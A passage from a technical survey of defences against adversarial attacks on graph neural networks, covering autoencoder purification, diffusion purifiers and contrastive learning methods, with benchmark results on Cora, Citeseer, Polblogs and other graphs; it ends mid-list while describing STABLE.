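In the anomaly test, the autoencoder reconstructs both edges and features, and the nodes with the largest errors count as suspicious. Huang and colleagues planted the anomalies by connecting all the nodes within random groups of 15 to one another, and by giving other nodes the features of very different nodes.

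The L∞ limit gave similar gains in most tests, but none on BlogCatalog (82.8%). The gains on PubMed were small, and the gain for clustering with the plain autoencoder was smaller than the standard deviation.

### Better generalisation is not robustness

When Huang and colleagues varied the size of the perturbations on Cora, the results depended much more on the feature changes than on the edge changes. As the feature changes grew, scores rose and then fell, perhaps because large changes destroy useful information. But the edge perturbation only reweighted true edges slightly, so this comparison provides little evidence about the effect of false edges.

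The scores in these experiments measure generalisation, which here means how useful the codes are for other tasks. Nobody attacked the trained models. The anomaly test comes closest to a test on a corrupted graph, since the planted groups consist largely of false edges, but the groups were random and the model's task was to find them.

A further result suggests that the gains come from regularisation. Increasing the attack from two gradient steps to four slightly lowered the scores for link prediction and clustering, and Huang and colleagues recommend a single step. One would expect training against a stronger attack to improve robustness. In the supervised experiments by Yang and colleagues, random noise improved clean accuracy about as often as adversarial noise did, and the same may be true for graph autoencoders. Training one with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones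 would show whether it is.

Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on clean graphs, because the model has to fit perturbed examples that may look nothing like real data. Zhou, Hu and Wang (2023) address this trade-off in *Robustness meets accuracy in adversarial training for graph autoencoder*. Their method, GAE-SFAT, handles structure and features in separate parts of the autoencoder and draws its training attacks from a smaller set of perturbations, which they consider more reasonable than the usual set. They report that, on three datasets, it kept the robustness of ordinary adversarial training, lost less clean accuracy, and did better than earlier methods under several kinds of perturbation. LR-BCD's limits on each node similarly narrow the set of perturbations. In both cases, the smaller set has to include the changes a real attacker would make, because training doesn't directly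 protect against anything outside it.

### Rebuilding the edges from a small code

An autoencoder can also clean a graph before another model uses it, which the literature calls purification. Zhang and Ma (2020), in *DefenseVGAE*, proposed this as a defence against poisoned edges:

1. Train a variational graph autoencoder on the attacked graph, with a code of 16 numbers per node.
2. Use the decoder to compute an edge probability for every pair of nodes.
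3. Keep the pairs with the highest probabilities as edges and discard the rest.
4. Train a GCN on the new edges and the original features.

They tested it with Nettack, limited to edge changes, on 500 nodes per graph that a GCN had classified correctly. The graphs include Polblogs, a network of 1,490 political blogs with two classes and no node features. The filter in the table is Jaccard-GCN on Cora and Citeseer, and SVD-GCN on Polblogs.

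| Graph and changes per target | GCN (%) | Filter (%) | DefenseVGAE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 1 | 54.8 | 68.6 | 81.8 |
| Cora, 3 | 12.0 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| Cora, 5 | 3.6 | 15.4 | 19.0 |
| Citeseer, 1 | 28.6 | 79.8 | 66.0 |
| Citeseer, 5 | 1.2 | 39.4 | 20.6 |
| Polblogs, 1 | 89.6 | 96.4 | 94.0 |
| Polblogs, 5 | 59.4 | 79.6 | 77.2 |

DefenseVGAE beat the filter only on Cora. When Metattack changed 5% of the edges, DefenseVGAE raised accuracy from 53.5% to 64.6% on Citeseer and from 77.2% to 93.3% on Polblogs, but only from 67.4% to 67.8% on Cora. On clean graphs, it lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points.

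Some of the protection against Nettack may come from adding edges rather than removing false ones. In those tests, Zhang and Ma gave the rebuilt graph 20 times as many edges as the attacked graph, because nodes with many neighbours are harder to attack. On Cora, a paper then has about 80 neighbours instead of four, so five false edges would account for only about 6% of them even if all five survived. The experiments do not show how many false edges survived.

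### Why a small code can drop a false edge

Training on the reconstruction loss pulls the codes of a false edge's endpoints together, so the edge will disappear only if something prevents the model from fitting it. In DefenseVGAE, the small size of the codes does this. Cora's codes contain about 43,000 numbers in total and have to describe 3.67 million pairs of papers. The model can describe many true edges at once by giving papers in the same group similar codes, but a lone false edge between two groups needs its own description.

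Two triangles show how tight the limit has to be. Nodes a, b and c form one triangle and d, e and f the other, and a false edge joins c to d. With one number per node, the model can give the first triangle the code 2 and the second −2. With two numbers, it can use vectors of length 2 at angles of 0° for a and b, 60° for c, 120° for d, and 180° for e and f. The decoder then gives these probabilities:

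| Pair | One number per node | Two numbers per node |
|---|---|---|
| a and b (true edge) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| a and c (true edge) | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| c and d (false edge) | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| a and d (no edge) | 0.02 | 0.12 |

With one number, the false edge gets a probability above 0.5 only if c and d have the same sign, and then the model gets some other pair wrong. With two numbers, the model fits all 15 pairs, and the false edge looks exactly like the true edge between a and c. The total loss (with w = 1) is 4.3 for the first set of codes and 1.3 for the second, so training will use the extra number to reproduce the false edge.

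A code that is too small also loses true edges. SVD-GCN limits the rank of the adjacency matrix directly. In Zhang and Ma's tests, it reached only 64.2% accuracy on the clean Cora graph, compared with 80.4% for a GCN. On Polblogs, which has two large groups, it lost less than two points. A tight limit therefore seems to suit graphs with a few large groups better than graphs with many small ones.

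A small code may not be enough to remove false edges either. Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, note that message passing makes the endpoints of a false edge more alike before decoding, so an inner-product decoder tends to rebuild the edge. They call this adversarial smoothing.

### Getting round the limit

An attacker who knows that the code keeps only group patterns can add false edges that form such a pattern. Suppose c has two true neighbours and the attacker also connects it to d, e and f. With one number per node, a positive code for c reproduces only its two true edges, and a negative code reproduces only the three false ones. The negative code gives the lower loss, so the autoencoder drops the true edges and keeps the false ones.

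The limit still means that one false edge is no longer enough for the attack. But an average Cora paper has only four neighbours, so about five edges into the same wrong group might be enough. DefenseVGAE's accuracy on Cora did fall from 81.8% with one change per target to 19.0% with five. Nettack pushes each target towards a single wrong class, so its later edges may happen to connect the target to the same wrong group.

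Zhang and Ma did not test an adaptive attack. Such an attack would have to pass gradients through the autoencoder's training and through the hard cut-off in step 3. The later poisoning attack by Li, Zhuang and colleagues suggests that passing gradients through the training is possible, and an attacker can replace the cut-off with a smooth function. The adaptive attack on SVD-GCN, which chooses false edges that fit the graph's strongest patterns, suggests that an adaptive attack would work here too.

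### Training an autoencoder to remove edges

If the defender has a clean training graph, as in an evasion attack, the autoencoder can learn directly to tell true edges from false ones. To train GPR-GAE, Lee and Park damage the clean graph at random. They add 1.5 false edges for every true one, hide 20% of the edges, and give the rest random weights that differ by up to a factor of three. The model learns from this damaged graph to give the original edges high scores and the added ones low scores.

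GPR-GAE gives every node a code of 1,024 numbers, 64 times as many as DefenseVGAE, so it does not depend on a small code. The encoder combines eight sums over different numbers of message-passing rounds, each sum with its own learned weights. The decoder is a trained network instead of an inner product, so similar codes for two nodes do not guarantee a high score.

At test time, the model scores the edges of the attacked graph, uses the scores as new edge weights and repeats this up to five times. Lee and Park prove that this process converges if each step shrinks the distance between any two graphs by at least a fixed factor. In their measurements on Cora, a step left at most 40% of the distance. If that held for all graphs, five steps would leave at most about 1% of the original distance to the end point. But the proof does not show that the end point is the clean graph, and they measured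 the shrinkage only with random false edges.

Lee and Park then attacked the purifier and the classifier together, in the inductive setting, with an attacker who knew both. The table shows accuracy on Cora:

| Model | No attack (%) | LR-BCD, 25% (%) | PR-BCD, 25% (%) | PR-BCD, 50% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.4 | 51.2 | 46.9 | 29.3 |
| GCN with GPR-GAE | 79.4 | 74.1 | 69.7 | 61.3 |
| GPRGNN, adversarially trained | 79.5 | 68.5 | 61.1 | 48.5 |
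| GPRGNN with GPR-GAE | 81.6 | 76.4 | 70.6 | 64.2 |

This is much stronger evidence than Zhang and Ma's. An ordinary GCN with the purifier did better than the adversarially trained GPRGNN, and the purifier barely reduced clean accuracy. Lee and Park also searched for the attack settings that worked best against their own defence, and found that a different loss function did more damage than the one Gosch and colleagues recommend.

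The attack needs too much memory to run on the large arXiv graph, so the model's worst case there is unknown. The GPR-GAE paper suggests that this memory requirement is an advantage of the defence, but the attack may become feasible later. The arXiv test instead used changes computed on a GCN and transferred to GPR-GAE. With 25% of the edges changed, GPR-GAE raised accuracy from 43.1% to 49.2%, a much smaller gain than on Cora, even though the attacker knew less.

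### A learned mask and low-rank codes

After a poisoning attack there is no clean graph to learn from. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RGDM*, train an autoencoder on the attacked graph and try to keep it from learning the false edges. They do not use it mainly as a cleaner, though. It helps to generate new labelled nodes, which they add to the attacked graph:

1. For every edge, a linear layer computes a score from the features of both endpoints. The encoder ignores edges with negative scores.
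2. The decoder rebuilds each node's features and edges. To save time, it first predicts which clusters of nodes the node connects to, then looks for neighbours only in those clusters.
3. A diffusion model learns the distribution of codes in each class and generates new ones.
4. The decoder turns these into new nodes, with features and with edges to existing nodes.
5. The classifier trains on the attacked graph together with the new nodes.

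The false edges therefore stay in the classifier's graph. On Citeseer, 785 new edges reduce the share of changed edges from 25% to 20.6%.

The autoencoder's loss has three parts:

L_C + τ_S L_S + τ_T Σᵢ>ᵣ σᵢ².

L_C measures how well the decoder reproduces the attacked graph, L_S measures how well it reproduces only the edges that the mask keeps, and σᵢ is the i-th largest singular value of the code matrix Z. If the singular values are 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.4 and r = 2, the last sum is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The penalty shrinks all but the strongest directions, so it restricts the code less than limiting it to 16 numbers does. Wang and colleagues choose r by cross-validation. After a 25% Metattack, the strongest fifth of the directions contained 78% to 84% of the label information on the three citation graphs, but a smaller share of the disturbance.

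The first two parts conflict on an edge that the mask rejects, because L_C pushes the decoder's output toward 1 and L_S pushes it toward 0. If the output is m and the edge's cluster is active, the two parts add up to (1 − m)² + τ_S m, which is smallest at m = 1 − τ_S/2. With τ_S = 1, the decoder would still give the rejected edge a value of 0.5, and it drops the edge completely only when τ_S is at least 2.

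A more basic weakness of the mask is that its linear layer adds a contribution from each endpoint, so it cannot compare the two. Suppose nodes of one class have the feature +1 and nodes of the other −1. The layer's scores for the pairs (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) then have the same sum as its scores for (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), so it cannot keep both kinds of edge within a class and reject both kinds between classes. The mask can learn to reject the edges of certain nodes, but not to single out edges between dissimilar nodes, which even the simple Jaccard filter removes.

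Wang and colleagues measured what each part adds, using a 25% Metattack and SG-GSR, a robust graph network that refines the edges as it trains. They started from DoG, an earlier generator of the same kind without these protections:

| Accuracy (%) | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG-GSR alone | 77.8 | 72.7 | 87.8 | 87.2 |
| With nodes from DoG | 75.6 | 71.0 | 85.3 | 85.1 |
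| Mask added | 76.6 | 72.1 | 86.3 | 85.9 |
| Low-rank penalty added | 77.4 | 73.1 | 87.2 | 86.6 |
| New decoder added (full RGDM) | 79.1 | 75.3 | 88.8 | 88.6 |

Nodes from a generator that had learned the false edges made SG-GSR worse. The mask and the penalty mostly repaired this damage. The new decoder helped the most and brought the result above SG-GSR alone on all four graphs. The gain was much larger for an ordinary GCN, from 47.5% to 61.4% on Cora. RGDM also added 1.7 points there without any attack, so some of its benefit comes from having more labelled nodes.

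In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues used the model to clean the attacked Cora graph instead of adding nodes to it. Cleaning raised ProGNN's accuracy from 69.7% to 71.0%, adding nodes raised it to 72.3%, and doing both raised it to 72.9%.

RGDM was also tested against adaptive attacks, in which Metattack altered the extended graph with the same number of edge changes as before. When the attack followed the gradient through the mask, accuracy on Cora was 76.9% with RGDM and 74.5% with SG-GSR alone. RGDM kept its advantage, but the attack was not designed specifically to find false edges that fit the strongest directions of the codes, which the penalty does not affect.

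*SPMGAE* removes suspicious edges before training a masked autoencoder, then reuses them as extra training data. Shen and colleagues adversarially select the features that their masked autoencoder hides.

### Diffusion models as purifiers

A diffusion model can clean a graph by adding noise until the false edges are no longer recognisable, then removing the noise step by step. Like an autoencoder's small code, the noise destroys details, and the model can restore only those that fit what it learned from clean graphs. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) call their version DiffSP in *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification*.

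At each noise level, every pair of nodes keeps its state (edge or no edge) with some probability and otherwise gets a new random state, with edges as common as in the graph as a whole. If the probability is 0.2, only about one in five false edges survives, but so does only one in five true edges. DiffSP therefore adds more noise where it suspects an attack. It scores each node by its local intrinsic dimensionality,

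−1 / [ (1/k) Σⱼ log(rⱼ/rₖ) ],

where r₁ to rₖ are the distances to the node's k nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer of the trained classifier. Distances of 1, 2 and 4 give a score of 1.4, and distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. A node with no close neighbours thus gets a high score, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that the attack has moved it away from the clean data. The noise on an edge depends on the product of its endpoints' scores.

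Removing the noise is random, so it could produce a plausible graph that differs from the original. DiffSP steers each step to reduce this uncertainty. Luo and colleagues report that DiffSP was more robust than earlier defences against nine evasion attacks. They call it "prior-free", meaning it makes no assumptions about the graph or the attack. However, the noise rule does assume that attacked nodes have high scores, and an attacker who knows the classifier could look for changes that keep the scores low.

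Wang and colleagues compared RGDM with DiffSP and GDDM, another diffusion purifier, by using each to purify graphs for SG-GSR after a 25% Metattack. DiffSP and GDDM lowered SG-GSR's accuracy by 0.4 to 3.0 points, while RGDM raised it on all four graphs. This is a hard test for DiffSP because it is meant to learn from clean graphs and clean up evasion attacks, but after a poisoning attack the graph it learns from already contains false edges.

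## Contrastive learning as a defence

The argument for contrastive learning as a defence is that true information about a node tends to appear in both altered views of the graph, while the effect of an attack may appear in only one. An encoder that keeps only what the views share should discard that effect. Guerranti, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods*, note that contrastive training has made image models more robust to adversarial changes, but consider it an open question whether it does the same for graph models.

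### Do the two views protect each other?

The argument holds only if one view is free of the attack. *Similarity Preserving Adversarial Graph Contrastive Learning* (In, Yoon and Park, 2023) points out that after a poisoning attack, the method makes both views from the attacked graph, so neither is certain to be clean. With GRACE's settings for Cora, a false edge survives in both views with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and in exactly one with probability 0.44. True edges have the same probabilities, so agreement between the views cannot distinguish them from false edges.

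In an evasion attack, the encoder trains on a clean graph, so neither view contains false edges. At test time, it normally receives only the attacked graph, with no second view for comparison. Contrastive training can therefore help only if the encoder has already learned to ignore the kind of change the attacker makes.

Random views do not teach the encoder to ignore false edges, because GRACE never adds an edge, while attackers mostly add them. For example, if a node and its two neighbours all have the value +1, the average over the node and its remaining neighbours is 1 whichever edges a view deletes, so training has nothing to correct. Adding a false neighbour with the value −1 would lower that average to 0.5.

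Even random deletions can change the representations a lot. Feng, Jing and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Graph Contrastive Learning with Information Regularization*, repeatedly deleted 3% of the remaining edges and features from two graphs of Amazon products. When 40% were left, the average cosine similarity between a node's original and new representations was below 0.5 on the photo products graph. When 16% were left, it was below 0.2 on both graphs. They conclude that contrastive encoders are not robust to adversarial attacks. However, losing 60% of the data is far more than a normal attack budget allows, and they added no false edges.

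One remedy is to add adversarial changes and false edges to the views, as *Towards Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2021) does with its method, GROC. GROC improved robustness in preliminary experiments, though the paper acknowledges that this "comes at a price".

When a view contains false edges, the positive pair is still the same node, but its neighbourhoods in the two views may indicate different classes. In and colleagues found that, in a one-layer GCN without ReLU, the added edges that change a node's representation most are those between nodes with few neighbours and dissimilar features. Suppose every node has two neighbours of its own class, and nodes have the value +1 in one class and −1 in the other. A node with value +1 then has a GCN output of 1. Adding an edge to another +1 node changes the output to 1.08, while adding an edge to a −1 node changes it to 0.58. Contrastive training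 pulls the representations from the clean and attacked neighbourhoods together, even though the attacked one contains misleading features.

When a method also uses neighbours as positives, a false edge directly creates a false positive pair, unless the method weights neighbours by the probability that their edges are true.

### Mutual information under the worst change

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Adversarially Robust Representation Learning on Graphs*, added an adversary to Deep Graph Infomax (DGI), the method that contrasts nodes with a summary of the graph. They judge an encoder e by the mutual information I(S; e(S)), which measures how much its output reveals about the input graph S. An encoder's vulnerability is the amount of this information that the worst permitted change can remove:

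V(e) = I(S; e(S)) − min_S′ I(S′; e(S′)).

An encoder that gives every node the same output has a vulnerability of zero, because it has no information to lose. Training therefore has to reward information as well as stability:

max_e I(S; e(S)) − β max{V(e), γ}.

If β = 1 and the vulnerability is above the tolerance γ, which Xu and colleagues set to 0.005, the clean information cancels out of this objective and training maximises the information left after the worst attack. If the vulnerability is below γ, the second term is constant and training is the same as without an adversary.

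The mutual information for a whole graph cannot be computed exactly, so DGI's scoring function provides an estimate. During training, projected gradient descent searches for the changes that lower this estimate most. The search may change 40% of the edges and move each feature by up to 0.1.

Xu and colleagues also connect vulnerability to classification. In two simplified models, where either only the edges or only the features depend on the class, they prove that

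V(e) = 1 − H(½ + g).

Here g is the extra error that an attack causes in the most robust classifier, and H is the binary entropy in bits, which is 1 at ½ and falls on both sides. An extra error of 10 percentage points corresponds to a vulnerability of 0.03, and 30 points to 0.28. For the general case with C equally common classes, they give a lower limit on the error of any classifier under attack:

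error ≥ 1 − (worst-case information + log 2) / log C.

With seven classes and a worst-case information of 0.5 (using natural logarithms), at least 39% of the predictions must be wrong. Above about 1.25, the lower limit on the error rate is negative and rules nothing out. A robust classifier therefore needs an encoder that keeps enough information under attack, but such an encoder may not be enough to make the classifier robust.

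In the tests, the attacker could change 20% of the edges. Each row of the table compares the method with plain DGI and with whichever of nine other methods did best in that row.

| Test on the attacked graph | DGI | Best other method | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy (%), Cora | 69.3 | 69.4 | 70.7 |
| Classification accuracy (%), Citeseer | 53.2 | 57.1 | 58.4 |
| Classification accuracy (%), Polblogs | 75.2 | 81.6 | 82.7 |
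| Link prediction AUC (%), Cora | 68.6 | 66.2 | 69.2 |
| Link prediction AUC (%), Citeseer | 57.6 | 61.3 | 59.8 |
| Link prediction AUC (%), Polblogs | 91.2 | 89.5 | 91.8 |
| Clustering (mutual information, %), Cora | 30.3 | 35.0 | 41.4 |
| Clustering (mutual information, %), Citeseer | 8.5 | 11.5 | 23.6 |
| Clustering (mutual information, %), Polblogs | 6.0 | 13.0 | 14.8 |

Xu and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.5% over existing methods, but this comes mostly from clustering, where the relative gain was 45.8%. In each of the other two tasks it was 1.8%. The gain over DGI in classification on Cora is smaller than DGI's standard deviation of 2.8 points. (A variational graph autoencoder did much worse than all the contrastive methods here, with an accuracy of 14.0% on Cora, about what guessing among seven classes would give.)

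### ARIEL: an adversarial view with an information penalty

Feng and colleagues kept GRACE's contrast between nodes and added a third view. Their method, ARIEL, repeats these steps:

1. Sample a part of the graph, to save memory.
2. Make two random views, G₁ and G₂, as in GRACE.
3. Start from the unaltered part and use projected gradient descent on both edges and features to find the view G_adv that disagrees most with G₁.
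4. Update the encoder to lower the combined loss.

The loss is

L_con(G₁, G₂) + ε₁ L_con(G₁, G_adv) + ε₂ L_info,

where L_con is GRACE's loss. ARIEL can increase ε₁ during training so that the task becomes harder gradually.

Feng and colleagues added the last term because training with the adversarial view alone sometimes failed to converge, for example on the photo products graph. The encoder could settle early on weights that made a heavily changed node look more like the original than a slightly changed one. Their penalty starts from a rule of information theory: two views made separately from the same graph cannot share more information with each other than either shares with the original. They apply this rule to similarities. If uᵢ, vᵢ and hᵢ are node i's representations in the first view, the second view and the original graph, then

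L_info = (1/n) Σᵢ max{0, 2s(uᵢ, vᵢ) − s(uᵢ, hᵢ) − s(vᵢ, hᵢ)}.

If the views have similarities of 0.7 and 0.8 with the original, a similarity of 0.9 between them gives a penalty of 0.3, while any similarity up to 0.75 gives none. The rule holds for mutual information but not for cosine similarity, so the penalty is a heuristic. For example, if both views happen to lose the same edges, their representations can match each other exactly and still differ from the original, so the penalty applies even though the encoder is working correctly.

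*ARIEL* (Tong, 2022) extended the method to whole graphs by treating each graph as one large node, and again reported greater robustness under attack.

### SP-AGCL: adding a view based on features

In and colleagues argue that an adversarial view makes an encoder lose information about the node features. To measure this, they linked each node to its ten nearest neighbours, once using the original features and once using the learned representations, and computed the share of feature-based links that also appeared among the representation-based ones. On Citeseer and on a graph of computer science co-authors, adversarial training lowered this overlap for GRACE at every attack strength, even though it raised accuracy.

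The five-paper graph may explain why. When a false edge joins papers 3 and 5, the difference between paper 3's "neuron" and "prime" signals, which identifies the topic, falls by 63%. Their sum, which reveals little about the topic, rises by only 10%. A GCN always averages over a node's neighbours, so the easiest way to make the two views agree is to give less weight to the difference. The negatives in the contrastive loss work against this, since the encoder must still give different nodes different embeddings, but they don't indicate which differences matter for the classes.

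SP-AGCL, the method of In and colleagues, adds a view that ignores the original edges and links each node to the nodes with the most similar features. Its loss is

L_con(G₁, G₂) + λ₁ L_con(G₁, G_adv) + λ₂ L_con(G₁, G_kNN),

where G_kNN is the graph of similar nodes. False edges cannot affect this view, even after a poisoning attack. SP-AGCL also restricts the adversary's feature changes to deleting words, because adding unlikely words could make the adversarial view too different from the clean one.

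The next table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier on each encoder's output, both on the clean graphs and after Metattack changed 25% of the edges before training. In the table, DGI-ADV is the method of Xu and colleagues, which ran out of memory on PubMed. The last row is a version of GRACE that replaces the GCN with a network that uses only node features.

| Method | Cora, clean (%) | Cora, attacked (%) | Citeseer, clean (%) | Citeseer, attacked (%) | PubMed, clean (%) | PubMed, attacked (%) |
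|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 82.1 | 51.3 | 74.9 | 61.2 | 85.9 | 71.3 |
| DGI-ADV | 83.7 | 48.1 | 76.6 | 60.6 | – | – |
| ARIEL | 80.9 | 52.8 | 76.7 | 62.7 | 81.2 | 70.7 |
| SP-AGCL | 83.9 | 65.0 | 75.9 | 69.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| GRACE without edges | 63.2 | 63.2 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 82.4 | 82.4 |

ARIEL was at most 1.5 points better than GRACE on the attacked graphs, and DGI-ADV was worse than GRACE on both graphs where it ran. SP-AGCL clearly beat all three. However, it was only slightly better than the edge-free network on Cora and Citeseer, and nine points worse on PubMed. When the same number of changes were made after training, the edge-free network beat SP-AGCL on all three graphs. When fewer changes were made, the edges were still useful on Cora and Citeseer. With 10% of Cora's edges changed before training, SP-AGCL reached 79.0%.

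In and colleagues also tested SP-AGCL with parts removed. With only the adversarial edge changes, accuracy on the attacked Cora graph was 50.6%, about the same as for plain GRACE. Adding the feature-similarity view raised it to 64.7%, and then adding the word deletions raised it to 65.3%. At this budget, nearly all the benefit on Cora therefore came from the feature-similarity view, which the attack could not affect. At a 15% budget, the word deletions added almost five points.

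These are transfer attacks, because In and colleagues used attacked citation graphs from a public collection instead of attacking each encoder separately. An attacker who targeted SP-AGCL could look for false edges between nodes with similar features.

ARIEL also did badly when In and colleagues added false edges at random, with the lowest accuracy in nine of the ten tests on Cora and all ten on PubMed. When they doubled the number of edges before training, ARIEL's accuracy on Cora fell from 80.9% to 57.6%, while GRACE's fell from 82.1% to 65.1% and SP-AGCL's from 83.9% to 76.8%. This fits the idea that ARIEL depends more on edges because it has lost feature information.

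The results on the other graphs support that idea less well. On PubMed, ARIEL started with the lowest accuracy and lost 8.6 points, compared with 10.2 for GRACE. On Citeseer, it ranked first or second in every test. In and colleagues also report that ARIEL did worse than GRACE on heterophilous graphs, where feature information should matter more, but this was true of only four of the six they tested.

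### Contrasting a GCN with a network that ignores edges

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, make the view without edges half of the model. Their method, GCN-MLP, encodes the unaltered graph with a GCN and the node features alone with a one-layer network (the MLP). If node i gets the codes gᵢ from the GCN and mᵢ from the MLP, the loss is

1 − (1/n) Σᵢ cos(gᵢ, mᵢ).

The final representation is βgᵢ + (1 − β)mᵢ, with β either 0.5 or chosen on the validation nodes. The method uses no random deletions, no adversary and no negatives. (Giving every node the same code would also reduce the loss to zero, so the loss alone does not guarantee useful codes.)

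Zhao and colleagues designed the model mainly for heterophilous graphs. They argue that errors in a node's own features and errors from its neighbourhood are only weakly related, so they partly cancel when the model adds the two codes. The method does less well on clean citation graphs, reaching 77.3% on Cora, compared with 80.0% for GRACE and 84.2% for the best contrastive method in the comparison.

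Unlike the other methods, GCN-MLP still has its second view, the MLP, at test time, and changed edges cannot affect that view. The argument from two views therefore works much better for GCN-MLP when the attack is on edges. It does not extend to attacks on features, because an altered word reaches both the MLP, directly, and the GCN, through message passing.

Zhao and colleagues tested this harder case with two white-box attacks, PGD and PR-BCD, that changed both edges and features at test time, at a perturbation rate of 15%. The table shows the lower of the two resulting accuracies. LOHA is a contrastive method that compares what neighbours have in common with how they differ, and FROND is a supervised network included as a robust baseline. Photo is the Amazon photo products graph, and the other three are small heterophilous graphs of university web pages.

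| Graph | GCN-MLP, clean (%) | GCN-MLP, attacked (%) | LOHA, clean (%) | LOHA, attacked (%) | FROND, clean (%) | FROND, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 93.4 | 75.4 | 86.5 | 52.8 | 92.0 | 14.2 |
| Texas | 78.4 | 67.0 | 69.7 | 32.7 | 74.9 | 65.1 |
| Wisconsin | 85.1 | 73.5 | 76.1 | 57.1 | 67.8 | 57.1 |
| Cornell | 73.8 | 52.2 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 63.2 | 43.8 |

GCN-MLP had the highest accuracy under both attacks on all four graphs, with a very large lead on Photo. The test sets for the other three graphs contain only about 37 to 50 pages each, so one page changes the accuracy by two or three percentage points.

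Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of attack. On Photo, GCN-MLP kept 90.6% accuracy under PGD but only 75.4% under PR-BCD, so PGD was far from the worst case. A stronger attack might reduce accuracy below 75.4%.

The comparison includes neither an ordinary GCN nor an MLP on its own, which makes it hard to tell how much contrastive training contributes. On Cornell, GCN-MLP scored 73.78% with the same standard deviation both without an attack and under each of four transferred edge attacks, so it seems to have made no use of the edges there. An MLP alone would be equally unaffected by false edges, and it might also withstand feature attacks well, because an altered feature could not spread to other nodes.

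### Adaptive attacks on contrastive encoders

There is no good evidence that contrastive training generally makes a model more robust to adaptive attacks than ordinary supervised training does. In the most direct comparison, Guerranti and colleagues attack the trained encoder and its linear classifier together, with full knowledge of both. They criticise earlier studies for relying on random changes or transfer attacks, which can make a contrastive encoder look more robust than it is.

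In one set of experiments, they classified whole graphs. The PROTEINS and DD datasets contain graphs of proteins, and NCI1 contains graphs of chemical compounds. The attacker could change 5% of the edges at test time. The table shows what share of its clean accuracy each model lost under the most damaging attack. GIN is a supervised graph network that sums the neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them. The last three models are contrastive.

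| Model | PROTEINS (%) | NCI1 (%) | DD (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 8.0 | 54.6 | 87.6 | 50.1 |
| GIN | 30.2 | 49.2 | 74.5 | 51.3 |
| GraphCL | 38.9 | 55.9 | 75.3 | 56.7 |
| InfoGraph | 50.8 | 78.1 | 68.9 | 66.0 |
| AD-GCL | 64.3 | 80.0 | 61.7 | 68.7 |

On average, all three contrastive methods lost more than either supervised network, but the results differed greatly between datasets. On DD, all three lost less than the GCN, and AD-GCL lost the least of all. AD-GCL trains with an adversary, but this adversary only deletes edges, which may explain why the method gave so little protection on the other two datasets.

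CLGA, a label-free attack described by In and colleagues, flips the edges with the largest gradients of the contrastive loss. On Polblogs, Xu and colleagues found that an attack that lowered the estimated mutual information reduced the accuracy of plain DGI to 75.2%. Four other attacks, three of which chose edges by how central their endpoints were, left accuracy between 84.8% and 86.6%. An attack aimed at the encoder's own training objective can therefore do much more damage than a generic one.

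In white-box tests of node classification by Zhao and colleagues, the contrastive method GCN-MLP was more accurate than the supervised FROND in every case. Results for the other six contrastive methods varied by dataset. On Photo, four of them were more accurate than FROND under both attacks, but on Texas all six were less accurate under both. FROND also has a different architecture from GCN-MLP, so their comparison does not show how the same encoder would perform if trained with labels.

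A newer method also trains with an adversary but has not been tested against an adaptive one. *ASPECT* (Li, Yang and Chen, 2026) computes two codes for each node, one for what it shares with its neighbours and one for how it differs from them, and learns how to mix them at each node. An extended version, ASPECT-S, generates changes to edges and features during training and shifts the mixture towards the code that changes less.

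Li and colleagues tested ASPECT-S by changing 10% of the edges with Metattack and masking 10% of the features. It reached 85.3% accuracy on Cora, compared with 84.1% without the adversarial training, 84.8% for ARIEL and 77.1% for GRACE. On the heterophilous Squirrel graph, adversarial training raised accuracy from 46.4% to 50.2%. But Metattack computed its changes on a fixed surrogate model, and the masked features were chosen at random. An attacker who knew how ASPECT-S mixes its two codes could look for changes that damage both.

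## Defending against edge and feature attacks together

In a citation graph, a defence can find false citations by checking them against a paper's words, or correct misleading words using the paper's true citations. A dual attack changes both edges and features, so it damages the information both repairs need. Most of the defences described so far, including Jaccard-GCN, SP-AGCL and GJDNet (Cui et al., 2026), rely on features to judge edges or add new ones.

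### What noise does to a similarity filter

The usual feature attack in this research is random noise. *Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement* (In et al., 2024) adds a random number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each feature of half the nodes. On Cora, this noise is much larger than the original features. A typical paper in the dataset contains about 18 of the 1,433 listed words, so its feature vector has a length of √18 ≈ 4.2, while the noise has a length of about 0.5 × √1,433 ≈ 18.9.

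Suppose a paper shares four words with a true neighbour and one word with a false neighbour. On clean data, the cosine similarities are 4/18 = 0.22 and 1/18 = 0.06. Adding noise to one end of the true edge makes that paper's vector much longer and lowers the similarity to about 0.05. A filter that removes the least similar edges would remove this true edge before a false edge between two clean papers. If both ends are noisy, the inner product varies by about 10 in either direction, which hides the difference between four shared words and one. The filter therefore tends to cut the true edges of noisy papers first, although these papers depend most on their true neighbours.

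In and colleagues measured how noisy features affect a filter that keeps edges between similar nodes. They tested it on Cora after Metattack had made edge changes equal to 25% of the original number of edges, and kept the half of the edges whose endpoints had the most similar features. With clean features, 96% of the kept edges came from the original graph, compared with 88% with noisy features. If all of Metattack's changes were additions, 80% of a random half would be original edges, so the noise removed about half of the filter's advantage.

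### The failure of STABLE

The clearest example of the problem is STABLE, a defence against poisoned edges by Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Representations Make A Stronger Defender*. It works in four steps:

1. Remove edges between nodes with dissimilar features.
2. Train a contrastive encoder on the remaining graph, using views that randomly restore a few of the removed edges.
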